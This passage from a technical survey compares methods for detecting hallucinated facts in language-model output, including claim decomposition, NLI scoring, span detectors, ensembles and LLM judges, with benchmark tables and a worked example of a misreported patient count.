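The strict rule can also make a checker look better than it is. Suppose the checker catches 80% of false facts. It flags a ten-fact claim with one false fact 87% of the time, because in another 7% of cases it misses the false fact but rejects a true one. In those cases it reaches the right verdict on the claim for the wrong reason.

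*CREDENCE* (2026) uses a strict rule under which a claim is refuted if any of its facts is refuted, undecided if none is refuted but at least one is undecided, and supported otherwise. Elsewhere, the paper describes the combined verdict as the majority label. The difference matters for claim B, which a majority vote would pass by three to one.

### One contradiction condemns the response

Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, present a strict detector called HallDetect that runs on a single consumer graphics card. A language model with seven to nine billion parameters splits the response into facts. The program then divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 chunks, which gives up to 31 overlapping pieces of different lengths, and an NLI model compares each fact with every piece. The score of a fact is

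score = highest P(entailment) − highest P(contradiction),

where the two highest values may come from different pieces. The hallucination score for a response with n facts is 1 minus the geometric mean of the fact scores (the nth root of their product). If any fact scores zero or less, the hallucination score is set to 1. The detector flags responses that score above 0.5.

With the invented probabilities from the previous section, the fact about 420 patients would score 0.02 − 0.93 = −0.91, which is enough to fail claim B. Unsupported additions are less certain to make a claim fail. The government grant had probabilities of 0.04 for entailment and 0.02 for contradiction, so it scores +0.02. If the other facts each score 0.95, a five-fact claim gets a hallucination score of 0.56 and fails, but a ten-fact claim gets 0.35 and passes. If the grant's two probabilities were swapped, both claims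 would fail outright. The rule is therefore strict about contradicted facts, but whether an unsupported fact makes a claim fail depends on tiny differences in probability and on the length of the response.

Oukelmoun and colleagues tested the detector on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, using three different language models as the splitter.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
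| NLI on the whole text | 0.833 | 0.517 | 0.638 |
| HallDetect with Llama 3.1 | 0.580 | 1.000 | 0.734 |
| HallDetect with Mistral | 0.627 | 0.970 | 0.762 |
| HallDetect with Gemma 2 | 0.643 | 0.961 | 0.771 |

HallDetect finds nearly every faulty summary but, as expected, it also flags many faithful ones. If half the summaries contain errors, these figures imply that it flags 53% to 72% of the faithful ones, compared with 10% for NLI on the whole text. On the same assumption, flagging every summary would give an F1 of 0.67, so part of the gain in F1 comes from flagging more summaries.

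Results on other datasets were similar or weaker. On summaries with deliberately inserted errors, F1 was 0.678 to 0.731, compared with 0.465 for NLI without splitting. On dialogue summaries, the best F1 was only 0.362, and nearly four in five flags were wrong. On biomedical questions, HallDetect did worse than a plain embedding detector when HallDetect used one of the three splitters.

Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of splitting the response, because HallDetect also splits the source. They have not yet compared HallDetect with SummaC or MiniCheck, the closest competing methods. In the *SummaC* experiments, whether splitting helped depended on the NLI model's training data.

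### Splitting as a way of reasoning

*CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) puts the whole procedure into one prompt. The prompt tells a language model to split the claim into smaller facts, find the phrase in the source that confirms or disproves each one, and label each fact as supported, contradicted or neutral. The model must then consider combinations of facts before applying the strict rule.

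They tried the prompt on eight models and three kinds of text: answers from AI search engines, long answers to everyday questions, and summaries of interviews. Each test had 250 supported and 250 unsupported claims. The table gives average accuracy for the four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

| Text | Plain prompt | CLATTER prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Search answers | 70.9% | 76.1% |
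| Long answers | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| Interview summaries | 75.0% | 79.7% |

Reasoning models gained 3.8 percentage points on average. The other four models gained about half that, and all four did worse on interview summaries.

Splitting does not seem to be the reason for the gain. In a smaller test with 100 claims per dataset, Eliav and colleagues added the instructions one at a time. Averaged over all models and datasets, accuracy was 74.1% with the plain prompt and 73.3% when the models only had to split the claim. It rose to 75.0% when they also had to separate contradicted from neutral facts, and to 76.4% when they had to find evidence. Differences of a point could be due to chance in a test this size.

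A manual check of two reasoning models supports this reading. With the plain prompt, they found the right evidence (or correctly found none) for about 70% of the facts they considered, compared with 97% to 98% with the CLATTER prompt. Splitting may still have helped by giving the models smaller statements to find evidence for. However, 5% to 8% of the claims lost some of their content when the models split them.

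### Does splitting make verdicts more accurate?

Other experiments also give mixed results. In *MiniCheck* (2024), checking atomic facts instead of whole claims barely changed GPT-4's performance, and it helped some specialised checkers but hurt others. A typical claim had two to four facts, so splitting required two to four times as many checks. *MiniCheck* recommends against splitting claims until doing so brings a clear benefit.

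Liu, Thoma and Rettinger found that splitting claims still did not beat checking them directly when stronger models were used. They compared three splitting methods with direct checking on CLEARFACTS, a collection of difficult claims that come with their evidence. With the larger of two Qwen3.5 models, direct checking had an F1 of 86.2% and the best splitting method 85.9%. With the smaller model, the scores were 87.6% and 83.5%. Splitting scored lower mainly because, under the strict rule, one wrongly refuted fact was enough to reject a true claim. Some of the apparent mistakes came from faulty or ambiguous labels.

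Splitting may help more when each fact needs its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting raised F1 by 6 points on a dataset that supplies separate evidence for each part of a claim. When every part was paired with the same evidence for the whole claim, the gain nearly disappeared. On another dataset, splitting without matching evidence lowered macro F1 by nearly 7 points. CLEARFACTS supplies the evidence in advance, so it cannot be used to test whether smaller facts make better search queries.

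Splitting is a particular worry for claims about numbers, like claim B. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that turning numerical claims into yes/no sub-questions made verdicts worse, mainly because some questions concerned side issues and misled the model's reasoning. A split that isolates the number could still be useful, because a program can compare 420 with 240 exactly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, describes a system called VeriFin that passes financial claims to a solver for logic and arithmetic. VeriFin accepted none of 600 false claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92.

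Splitting a claim too little can let unsupported parts pass the check. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that when the splitter left a statement with several parts intact, the checker often accepted the whole statement on evidence for only some of them.

### When every fact is true and the claim is false

The main objection to splitting is that it can lose the relation between facts. Suppose the article about Dr Osei also says: "The clinic lost power in May 2021. In June, the team paused the trial because a drug shipment was late." A model writes that the team paused the trial in June 2021 because the clinic had lost power. A splitter might produce these facts:

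- The clinic lost power.
- Dr Osei's team paused the trial.
- The pause was in June 2021.

All three facts are true, so even the strict rule passes the claim, although the claim's stated cause is false. Checking a fourth fact, "The team paused the trial because the clinic lost power", would catch the error. But this fact contains two events and the link between them, so a splitter designed to produce the smallest possible units may not include it.

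Rawte, Tonmoy and colleagues (2025), in *FACTOID*, illustrate this objection with the claim that the Obama administration shut down the Amber Alert programme, which publicises child abductions, because of the October 2013 government shutdown. They argue that splitting the claim makes it unclear which shutdown caused the other. But one of the three facts in their own split is that the programme's shutdown "was because of the government shutdown", so their example doesn't show this. The objection is sound, but it applies only when a splitter drops the relation between the facts.

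Rawte and colleagues propose an alternative, Factual Entailment, that keeps the text whole. A single system predicts whether the source supports or refutes the text, which words are wrong, and whether the error concerns a number, time, person or place. They report 40% higher accuracy than standard entailment methods. However, they made the errors in their dataset by replacing numbers, names and places and then paraphrasing, so the gain does not show that the system detects false causes or a false order of events. Checking single atomic facts would also expose most of the errors in their dataset.

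Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, test the objection. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, had a language model list the events in each, shuffled the list and had the model write a new summary in the shuffled order. In one original summary, a man's violence leads to a break-up and the woman then goes out with someone else. In the shuffled version, her outing seems to provoke the violence. Human checkers found that at least 96% of the sampled rewrites changed the meaning and that nearly all kept the events intact.

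| Method | What it checks | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Atomic facts | 0.505 |
| SummaC, trained layer | Sentences | 0.559 |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 0.566 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | Whole text | 0.642 |
| DoveScore | Atomic facts and their order | 0.653 |

FActScore did no better than guessing. The whole-text judge used the same language model, GPT-4o-mini, and scored 14 points higher, which is good evidence that checking facts in isolation discards useful information. The whole-text judge was not reliable either, but it might do better with a newer model or shorter sources, since GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and the sources average 4,200 words.

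DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own reply to the problem. It separates events from lasting descriptions, checks each, and then compares the order of the verified events in the two texts:

DoveScore = α × (share of events supported) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions supported),

where α is the share of facts that are events. The order score is 1 minus the fraction of event pairs in the wrong order. If a text has four true events and swaps two neighbours, one of the six pairs is wrong, so the order score is 0.83. With four true descriptions as well, the total is 0.92. Averaging again hides a single error, and when only 5% to 15% of pairs were out of order, DoveScore's AUC fell to 0.579. Qwen3 32B, reading the whole text, reached 0.592. Overall, DoveScore repairs most of the damage from splitting but offers little advantage over not splitting.

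*TriQua* keeps the relation attached to the fact. It stores a core triple with optional qualifiers for time, place, cause or sequence. The claim about the power cut would become

(Dr Osei's team, paused, the trial), time: June 2021, cause: the clinic lost power.

The checker judges the whole unit and marks the faulty part, here the cause. On 200 varied answers, a judge model rated 98.5% of *TriQua*'s facts as following from the original text, compared with 92.9% for plain triples. This suggests that qualifiers help preserve meaning, although Liu, Thoma and Rettinger did not test false causes separately. Qualifiers cannot capture a relation that the text only implies, such as an order of events that readers infer from the order of sentences.

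CLATTER's instruction to check combinations is meant for another version of the problem, in which each fact seems true separately but the combination is false. Eliav and colleagues give the example of a source that mentions two people called Ann Jansson, a footballer and a racewalker who won a medal. A claim that the footballer won the medal splits into two facts that each seem true. In the manual analysis, the models followed the instruction but never found a contradiction of this kind. The analysis covered only 80 outputs produced with the CLATTER prompt, and these may have contained few such cases, so it is still unknown whether the instruction works.

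A checker can test the whole claim as well as its parts and flag the claim if either check fails. This takes little extra work and can catch a false causal link between the parts, but it adds another chance of a false alarm. To check the order of events across sentences, the checker would need the whole passage.

### Marking the wrong words directly

A span detector marks the words in the output that are wrong, without first splitting claims into smaller facts. LettuceDetect, a widely used example, processes the source and the output together and classifies each output token as supported or not. It was trained on the error annotations in RAGTruth. Another approach is to train a language model to list the wrong phrases.

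Yamada and Arase compared both with a method that also points to evidence. Their model hides one token of the output at a time and looks for the source token that best fits the gap. If the best match is weak, the method marks the hidden token as an error. Otherwise, the matching source token serves as evidence. The table gives results on 900 answers and 900 news summaries from RAGTruth, counted by character.

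| Detector | Answers: precision | Answers: recall | Answers: F1 | Summaries: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 66.9% | 62.1% | 64.4% | 44.6% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 35.6% | 39.8% | 47.6% |
| Yamada and Arase | 40.9% | 82.7% | 54.8% | 40.3% |

The new method's high recall on answers comes almost entirely from catching unsupported additions. Across both tasks, it found 76% to 83% of unsupported text but only 16% to 18% of contradicted text. One summary said that a pharmacists' association "urged" certain laws, but the source said the association opposed them. The method matched the two verbs but did not flag the error.

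Yamada and Arase attribute such misses to the similar wording around the error, but the method's design makes some of them unavoidable. When the method hides the number in claim B, the remaining text is "Dr Osei's team enrolled … patients in Accra in 2021". If each number is a single token, this text is identical whether the hidden number was 240 or 420, so both get the same score. The method would find 240 in the source, count the strong match as support and pass the claim. Comparing the hidden word with the one found in the source would expose the error, but the comparison would also have to accept paraphrases such as "found" for "located".

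### Linking flagged words to evidence

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, combine splitting with span marking. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model splits each sentence of an answer into facts without seeing the source.
2. A judge model compares each fact with overlapping windows of 25 source sentences.
3. The judge checks the fact again against the full source, using the earlier result only as a hint about where to look.
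4. The system marks the words behind each failed fact and, if the source contradicts them, shows the conflicting passage. One failed fact flags the whole answer.

The second check can accept facts that the first check misses because their evidence is spread across the source. In one example, an answer includes the claim that verified new users can extend a free trial once by seven days. The source gives the plan, the eligibility rules and the length of the extension in different sentences, and no short window contains them all. The first check finds too little evidence, but the second combines the sentences and accepts the fact.

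Yu and colleagues tested the system on two relabelled versions of RAGTruth, because the original labels miss many errors. RAGTruth++ covers 408 responses and raises the number of marked errors from 86 to 865. RAGTruth-Enhance, which Yu and colleagues made themselves, covers 2,675 responses. Many of the newly marked errors are partial fabrications. In one, 100 people fell ill according to the source, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the summary has "100 passengers and 5 crew".

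| Test set | System | Span precision | Span recall | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth-Enhance | RT4CHART | 39.9% | 58.6% | 47.5% |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | LettuceDetect | 72.7% | 29.4% | 41.9% |
| RAGTruth++ | RT4CHART | 50.8% | 33.6% | 40.4% |
| RAGTruth++ | LettuceDetect | 91.2% | 13.5% | 23.5% |

RT4CHART finds more of the wrong text than LettuceDetect, but it often marks a whole sentence when only part of it is wrong. LettuceDetect marks less text, but its marks are usually correct. The comparison somewhat favours RT4CHART because LettuceDetect learned from the original labels, which omit many of these errors. For RAGTruth-Enhance, a language model also chose which labels people should review, so errors that language models overlook are more likely to remain unmarked.

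Here splitting clearly helps, but mainly with locating errors. GPT-4o mini, the judge in the main tests, had a span F1 of 8.1% when it had to list the wrong words in RAGTruth++ from a single prompt, compared with 40.4% for the full system. The difference was much smaller for deciding whether an answer contained any error, with an F1 of 72.7% for the single prompt and 77.6% for the full system.

Contradictions remain difficult to detect. On RAGTruth-Enhance, RT4CHART identified 40.9% of the answers that contradicted their source, and 62.9% of its contradiction verdicts were right. For the contradictions it found, its evidence passages overlapped with the correct ones with an F1 of 54.8%. It can also miss changes in certainty, because a cautious statement and a definite one may share nearly all their content. In one case, the source said that a fraternity would need to establish damages to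 sue a magazine, but the generated summary said that the fraternity "cannot demonstrate actual financial harm".

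## Do combinations of methods catch more than any one of them?

A detector that combines several methods can catch more than the best of them alone, but most published gains are small, and some combinations do no better than one of their methods. Combining methods can help only if they make different mistakes and there is some way to determine which is right when they disagree.

### Three ways to combine detectors

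The simplest ensemble is a weighted sum. With one score from an NLI model and one from a similarity measure,

score = α × NLI score + (1 − α) × similarity score,

where α is a weight between 0 and 1 that researchers choose on labelled examples.

A trained classifier takes the scores as inputs, often with simple measurements such as the length of the claim. It learns from labelled claims how much weight to give each input and whether a higher value makes fabrication more or less likely. This makes it more flexible than a fixed sum, but it can also learn patterns that hold only in its training data.

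When the methods run in sequence, similarity finds the relevant passage and NLI judges the claim against it. *FacTeR-Check* (Martín, Huertas-García and colleagues, 2021) is an early system of this kind for hoaxes about COVID-19. It searches a database of hoaxes that fact-checkers have already debunked for those most similar to a new claim, then uses an NLI model to test whether the claim repeats one of them. Entailment counts against the claim here because the premise is known to be false. The NLI step is needed because a message denying a hoax can be nearly as similar to the hoax as a message spreading it. On a standard set of English sentence pairs, the NLI model chose the right label 87.7% of the time, but it recognised only 75% of the contradictions.

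*HalluScan* (2026) applies the same sequence to model output. It splits a response into atomic facts, finds the most similar passage for each, and scores the response as 1 minus the average entailment probability. This average can hide a single error, as FActScore's does.

The weak point of running a search and then NLI is that NLI cannot use a passage the search missed. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) measured this on 166 scientific claims, using a search that relied mostly on embedding similarity. The top-ranked sentence was relevant evidence for 56% of the claims, while the top five included at least one relevant sentence for 94%. Giving the NLI model all five, one at a time, and weighting the results by relevance raised its macro F1 from 0.571 to 0.724. A system that keeps only the closest passage,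 as *HalluScan* does, may therefore miss much of the relevant evidence during the search.

### Different mistakes are necessary but not enough

Suppose three detectors each catch four of six fabricated claims, and the ensemble flags a claim if at least two of them do.

| Fabricated claim | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Miss | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| 2 | Miss | Hit | Hit | Hit |
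| 3 | Hit | Miss | Hit | Hit |
| 4 | Hit | Miss | Hit | Hit |
| 5 | Hit | Hit | Miss | Hit |
| 6 | Hit | Hit | Miss | Hit |

The majority catches all six because no two detectors miss the same claim. If all three missed claims 1 and 2, the majority would miss them too, and the vote would be no better than any one detector. If each detector caught only two claims, and no two caught the same one, the majority would catch none, which is worse than any one detector. Flagging a claim whenever any detector does would catch all six, but the detectors' false alarms would add up, as they do when one failed fact is enough to flag a claim.

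Su, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, measured how far the mistakes of real detectors differ. They compared two groups of methods on answers to factual questions. One group uses signals from the model that wrote the answer, such as how probable it found each word, and the other checks the answer against passages from Wikipedia. For each pair of detectors they calculated three numbers:

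- Disagreement is the share of items that exactly one of the two gets right.
- Ideal gain is how much accuracy would rise above the better detector's if someone always picked the right verdict.
- Error correction is how often one detector is right when the other is wrong.

Detectors 1 and 2 in the table disagree on four of the six claims, and each correctly classifies every claim the other gets wrong. Their ideal gain is 33 percentage points. The real averages are much lower.

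| Pair | Disagreement | Ideal gain | Error correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the model's own signals | 31.5% | 11.8 points | 50.3% |
| Both check Wikipedia | 37.9% | 10.2 points | 49.6% |
| One of each | 42.8% | 14.4 points | 63.4% |

Mixed pairs have the most to gain, but nobody can pick the right verdict every time. Su and colleagues also built five actual combinations and tested them on six sets of questions with two models. At least one of the five beat every method used alone in 10 of the 12 tests, but which one did so varied. A given combination was less dependable. For example, one added the answering model's uncertainty to the verdict of a language model that had read the passages. Its AUC was higher than both parts' in six tests, but lower than the better part's in five.

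A poor rule for combining models can waste useful differences between them, as in an experiment by Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues. For each of 2,035 scientific and clinical claims, an NLI model and a language model classified the evidence as supporting the claim, contradicting it or insufficient. The ensemble answered "support" or "contradict" only if both models gave that verdict, and otherwise answered "not enough evidence". Macro F1 fell from 0.794 to 0.739 with Qwen3 8B as the language model, and also fell with the two other language models they tried.

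The two models made different mistakes. The NLI model was right on 190 claims that Qwen3 got wrong, and picking the correct model for each claim would have given a macro F1 of 0.834. But when the models disagreed, Qwen3 was right about six times as often as the NLI model. The rule didn't account for this, so it corrected 11 of Qwen3's verdicts and overturned 133 correct ones.

Part of the problem was how the researchers had set up the NLI model. They left out the neutral probability when combining its results, so that unrelated sentences would not outweigh a relevant one. The verdict could therefore depend on the very small probability that remained. For one claim with insufficient evidence, 97% of the weighted probability was neutral, but slightly more than half of the remaining 3% was for entailment, so the verdict was "support". On the claims from SciFact, one of the two datasets, the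 NLI model was about as accurate as the language models, yet the rule still cut accuracy by 17 to 19 points. Every claim there is either supported or contradicted, so falling back on "not enough evidence" was always wrong.

Agreement between methods is more useful as a sign of confidence. When the NLI model and Qwen3 agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 81% for Qwen3 overall. But they agreed on only 31% of the claims, so a system that sent every disagreement to a person would leave the other 69% to be checked by hand.

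### A benchmark that runs on a laptop

Using only methods that run on a CPU, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, compared a weighted sum of embedding similarity and NLI with four single detectors. These were ROUGE-L, embedding similarity, BERTScore and an NLI model with 184 million parameters.

They ran all five on the three HaluEval tasks: answers to questions, dialogue replies and news summaries. For each task they used 1,000 items to choose thresholds and weights and another 2,000 for testing, with errors in about half. The table gives the AUC.

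| Detector | Questions | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.817 | 0.612 | 0.563 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.736 | 0.656 | 0.528 |
| BERTScore | 0.821 | 0.637 | 0.469 |
| NLI | 0.795 | 0.713 | 0.567 |
| Similarity and NLI | 0.873 | 0.749 | 0.574 |

The ensemble beat the next-best detector by more than chance would explain on questions (0.052, 95% interval 0.032 to 0.073) and on dialogue (0.036, 95% interval 0.015 to 0.057). Its lead of 0.007 on summaries could easily be chance. At the chosen thresholds for questions, the ensemble caught 77% of the errors and NLI alone caught 63%. The figures also imply that the ensemble wrongly flagged about 16% of correct answers, compared with 9% for NLI.

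The best weight on NLI was 0.4 for questions, 0.9 for dialogue and 0.3 for summaries. These weights depend on how widely each score varies as well as on how useful it is. NLI probabilities often lie close to 0 or 1, so even a small similarity term can reorder claims that NLI scores almost equally. On dialogue, adding similarity with a weight of only 0.1 raised the AUC from 0.713 to 0.749, although Faujdar and Kadvani conclude that dialogue relies almost entirely on NLI.

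### Similarity as evidence of error

On HaluEval, Faujdar and Kadvani count high similarity to the source as evidence that an answer is wrong. They chose this direction in advance because the benchmark's wrong answers tend to overlap with the source more than its correct answers do. Sinha counted similarity as evidence of support and got worse-than-random results on the same dataset.

The choice works for near-misses like claim B but can fail for complete fabrications. The next table uses invented similarity values, the invented entailment probabilities from earlier, and the weight for questions, α = 0.4. A higher total means the claim looks more suspicious.

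| Claim | 1 − entailment | Similarity | Total if similarity suggests error | Total if similarity suggests support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A (faithful) | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Claim B (420 for 240) | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| Claim C (different study) | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.88 |

When the combination treats similarity as a sign of error, claim C gets a lower suspicion score than the faithful claim A, although NLI alone would have caught C. Treating similarity as a sign of support puts all three claims in the right order, but gives claim B a much lower suspicion score than NLI alone would.

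The gain on questions may also come partly from the format of HaluEval's answers. NLI wrongly flagged short correct answers such as "two" and "Queen Margrethe II", because a bare name or number contains little for NLI to check. Short answers also score low on similarity and are more often correct in HaluEval, so the similarity term could correct these false alarms just by picking out short answers. This would also explain why ROUGE-L beat NLI on questions.

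### Why every detector failed on summaries

Faujdar and Kadvani suggest two causes for the near-random results on summaries. HaluEval's false summaries are mostly faithful, with small factual changes, so the correct text dominates any measure of overlap. Most of the detectors also received only part of the source. Half the articles are longer than 3,458 characters, but the NLI model received only the first 800, so it could not detect an error if the sentence refuting the claim came later.

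To test the second cause, they gave the same NLI model more of each article.

| Characters of source | AUC |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0.507 |
| 800 | 0.567 |
| 1,600 | 0.629 |
| 3,200 | 0.577 |

More text helped up to a point, but performance fell again at 3,200 characters. At that length the typical input was 629 tokens, more than the 512 the model was configured for.

They then split each article into 800-character chunks, compared every summary sentence with every chunk, and averaged the highest values, as the simpler version of SummaC does. The AUC rose from 0.567 to 0.683 with the same NLI model, but this needed about twenty times as many NLI calls. On their laptop, the original test of 2,000 summaries took about nine minutes, so the chunked version would take roughly three hours.

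Truncation was clearly a large part of the problem, but 0.683 is still well below the results on questions and dialogue. The small size of the errors may explain some of the remaining gap. Using the lowest sentence score instead of the average gave an AUC of only 0.633, perhaps because this rule causes more false alarms.

Fixing the input improved the NLI detector by 0.116, whereas adding similarity had improved it by 0.007. Faujdar and Kadvani did not combine similarity with the chunked detector, so it is still unknown whether an ensemble would help on summaries once the NLI detector receives the whole article.

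### A classifier that can decline to answer

*HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) trains a linear classifier on the output of two NLI models. The system divides the source and the response into windows of 320 tokens, scores pairs of windows with both models, and keeps the highest and average probabilities. The classifier combines these with word overlap and the lengths of the two texts, and each HaluEval task has its own version.

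The data was split into five parts, and each part was scored by a classifier trained on the other four, so that no classifier was tested on its own training examples. F1 was 0.979 on questions, 0.776 on summaries and 0.739 on dialogue. The contribution of each component was tested on summaries.

| Version (summaries, development set) | F1 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.768 |
| Without length and word overlap | 0.755 |
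| With one NLI model | 0.750 |
| Without contradiction probabilities | 0.747 |
| Without entailment probabilities | 0.723 |

The second NLI model thus added about two points. Goswami and Kurra attribute the near-perfect result on questions to short, self-contained answers. But the classifier also received each answer's length, which alone can separate right answers from wrong ones in HaluEval's question set. Goswami and Kurra did not repeat these tests on questions, so it is unclear how much NLI contributed there.

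The system also calibrates its scores so that they work as probabilities. About 80% of the claims it scores at 80% should be fabricated. The average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual shares of fabricated claims was 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. This is probably optimistic, because Goswami and Kurra seem to have fitted the calibration on the same predictions they used to measure the gap.

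Calibration also depends on how common errors are. About half the items in HaluEval contain one. If only 5% of a system's claims were fabricated, and the errors were otherwise similar, a stated probability of 90% would correspond to an actual probability of about 32%. The probabilities would need to be recalibrated before anyone relied on them.

With calibrated scores, the detector can abstain on the claims whose verdicts would be least certain and leave them for a person to check. The table compares judging every item with abstaining on about 10% of them. Recall under abstention is calculated here from the published precision and F1.

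| Task | Precision, all items | Precision, abstaining | Recall, all items | Recall, abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 98.4% | 99.8% | 97.4% | 96% |
| Summaries | 71.2% | 79.8% | 85.1% | 77% |
| Dialogue | 70.6% | 78.3% | 77.6% | 67% |

Abstaining on uncertain items should normally raise both precision and recall on the rest. Recall fell here because the system also applied a stricter threshold for flagging a claim. Some of the gain in precision therefore came from flagging fewer claims, which doesn't require abstaining. Recall on dialogue fell from 78% to 67%, a large loss for a user who mainly wants to catch partial fabrications.

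### When extra signals add little

*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches* (Marturi and Elwazzan, 2025) combines four methods to find spurious sentences in simplified scientific abstracts. The work was done for a competition at CLEF 2025, a conference on evaluating information systems. The methods are embedding similarity, an NLI model, an LLM judge (Llama 3.3 70B) and a BERT classifier that reads only the simplified sentence. A small neural network combines the eight scores they produce. The table gives results on 3,379 sentences.

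| Detector | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier (no source) | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| LLM judge | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| NLI, entailment | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| NLI, contradiction | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| All signals combined | 0.95 | 0.68 |

The ensemble only matched the BERT classifier on F1 and the LLM judge on AUC. Its F1 was 0.95, but flagging every sentence would score about the same, because the published precision figures imply that about 90% of the sentences are spurious. In a second test, where the system had to search for the source passages itself, the ensemble's AUC was 0.64, below the judge's 0.70.

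The BERT classifier may detect a style that spurious sentences share, but it cannot check a claim against its source. It would give claim B the same score whether the figure in the article was 240 or 420. An ensemble trained mostly on spurious sentences can learn to rely on this kind of stylistic signal and lose much of what the judge contributes.

Marturi and Elwazzan had more success when they classified types of error in simplified sentences. Their combination of a fine-tuned DeBERTa model and the LLM's verdicts had a higher F1 than the other systems in every category. For sentences with no error, its F1 was 0.763, compared with 0.680 for the LLM alone. They did not report results for DeBERTa alone, so that model may account for much of the gain.

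### Votes among similar models

Voting was already common in SHROOM, a 2024 competition to detect errors in machine translations, paraphrases and dictionary definitions. Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (2024) report in *SemEval-2024 Task 6* that 42 teams took part and many of the best systems used ensembles or fine-tuning. Where teams did not know which model had written the text, the top accuracy was 84.7%, compared with 69.7% for the organisers' baseline. The high-ranking teams also tended to submit more entries, which gave them more chances of a good score.

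An ensemble from that competition shows that a majority vote can add little when its members are similar. *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Grigoriadou, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2024) combined the votes of a ready-made hallucination detector, a fine-tuned version of it and an NLI model. Accuracy was 79.9%, compared with 79.5% for the best member alone, a difference of about six items on a test of 1,500. Two of the three members were versions of the same model, so they probably shared many mistakes and could outvote the third.

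Ensembles made up only of NLI models have had mixed results. Maksimov (2024), in "DeepPavlov at SemEval-2024 Task 6", reports that one did better than more complicated models, whereas the pair of NLI models in "The Semantic Illusion" wrongly flagged 57% of faithful answers. Some researchers use panels of LLM judges, but these judges can also make the same mistakes as one another.

In the main task of SciHal, a 2025 competition organised by Li, Palfi and colleagues (2025), teams decided whether scientific abstracts entailed a claim from an AI research assistant, contradicted it or left it unverifiable. Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025) won with the system described in *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*, which takes a majority vote among three relatively small NLI encoders fine-tuned on the competition's data. The scores are F1 averaged over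 the three labels, weighted by label frequency.

| Method | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, majority of ten answers | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1, claim split first | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.49 |
| Best single fine-tuned encoder | 0.57 |
| Vote of three fine-tuned encoders | 0.60 |

The vote scored three points higher than its best member, but this result comes from only 500 claims, and Schopf and colleagues chose the three members for doing well on the competition's leaderboard. Repeated answers from GPT-4o helped little, perhaps because combining ten answers from one model can even out random variation but not its consistent mistakes.

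The comparison with large language models is also somewhat unfair. The test set contains only claims on which a human expert and an LLM-based detector initially disagreed, so it over-represents cases that language models find difficult. Many labels are also inconsistent. Annotators sometimes marked missing information as a contradiction and sometimes as unverifiable, and a fine-tuned model can learn these habits from the training data.

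In *From RAG to Reality*, another SciHal team, Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov (2025), trained a classifier on embeddings of the claim and reference, together with NLI probabilities. It consistently scored below a single NLI encoder that they had fine-tuned on the competition's data. A likely reason is that the classifier can only reweigh what the existing models extract, whereas fine-tuning can change what the encoder extracts.

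### Similarity, roles and NLI together

No published ensemble appears to combine embedding similarity, semantic roles and NLI, but several systems use two of the three. Faujdar and Kadvani combine embedding similarity with NLI, SRLScore can compare roles by the similarity of their word vectors, and Cattan and colleagues use entailment models to judge questions about roles.

Elchafei and Abu-Elkheir come closest to using all three. Their system uses roles, NLI and a confidence score, but not embedding similarity. They did not test it with one component removed, so there is no evidence that the combination works better than NLI alone.

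For claim B, the three methods would probably work better in sequence than with their scores added together. Similarity could find the sentence about enrolment in Accra, role labelling could pair "420 patients" with "240 patients", and NLI could check whether the two are compatible. If the scores were added, the high similarity and the four matching roles would partly offset the contradiction that NLI found. But a sequence needs every step to work, so a mistake in the search or the role labelling could still let claim B pass.

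## Do language models used as judges find errors that smaller detectors miss?

An LLM judge is a large language model used to check whether a source supports a claim. It can find the relevant sentence, compare the details and draw an inference in one pass, so it doesn't need a separate search or role-labelling step. The strongest recent judges catch more fabrications than smaller detectors, but they also wrongly flag more claims that the source supports.

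### What the judge receives

The prompt contains the source, the claim and an instruction. For claim B, the instruction might be to compare each detail only with the article, then answer "supported" or "not supported". The model gives a verdict and, if asked, its reasons. Good reasons for claim B would be that the team, place and year match but the article gives the number of patients as 240, not 420.

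It helps to ask a judge for its reasons before its verdict, because each token a language model writes depends on the text before it. If the model has already written "240, not 420", that mismatch can influence its verdict, whereas reasons written after the verdict can't change it. Unlike a similarity score, a judge can treat a single mismatch as decisive. However, the written reasons may not be accurate, and the verdict may not follow from them.

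### One replaced phrase

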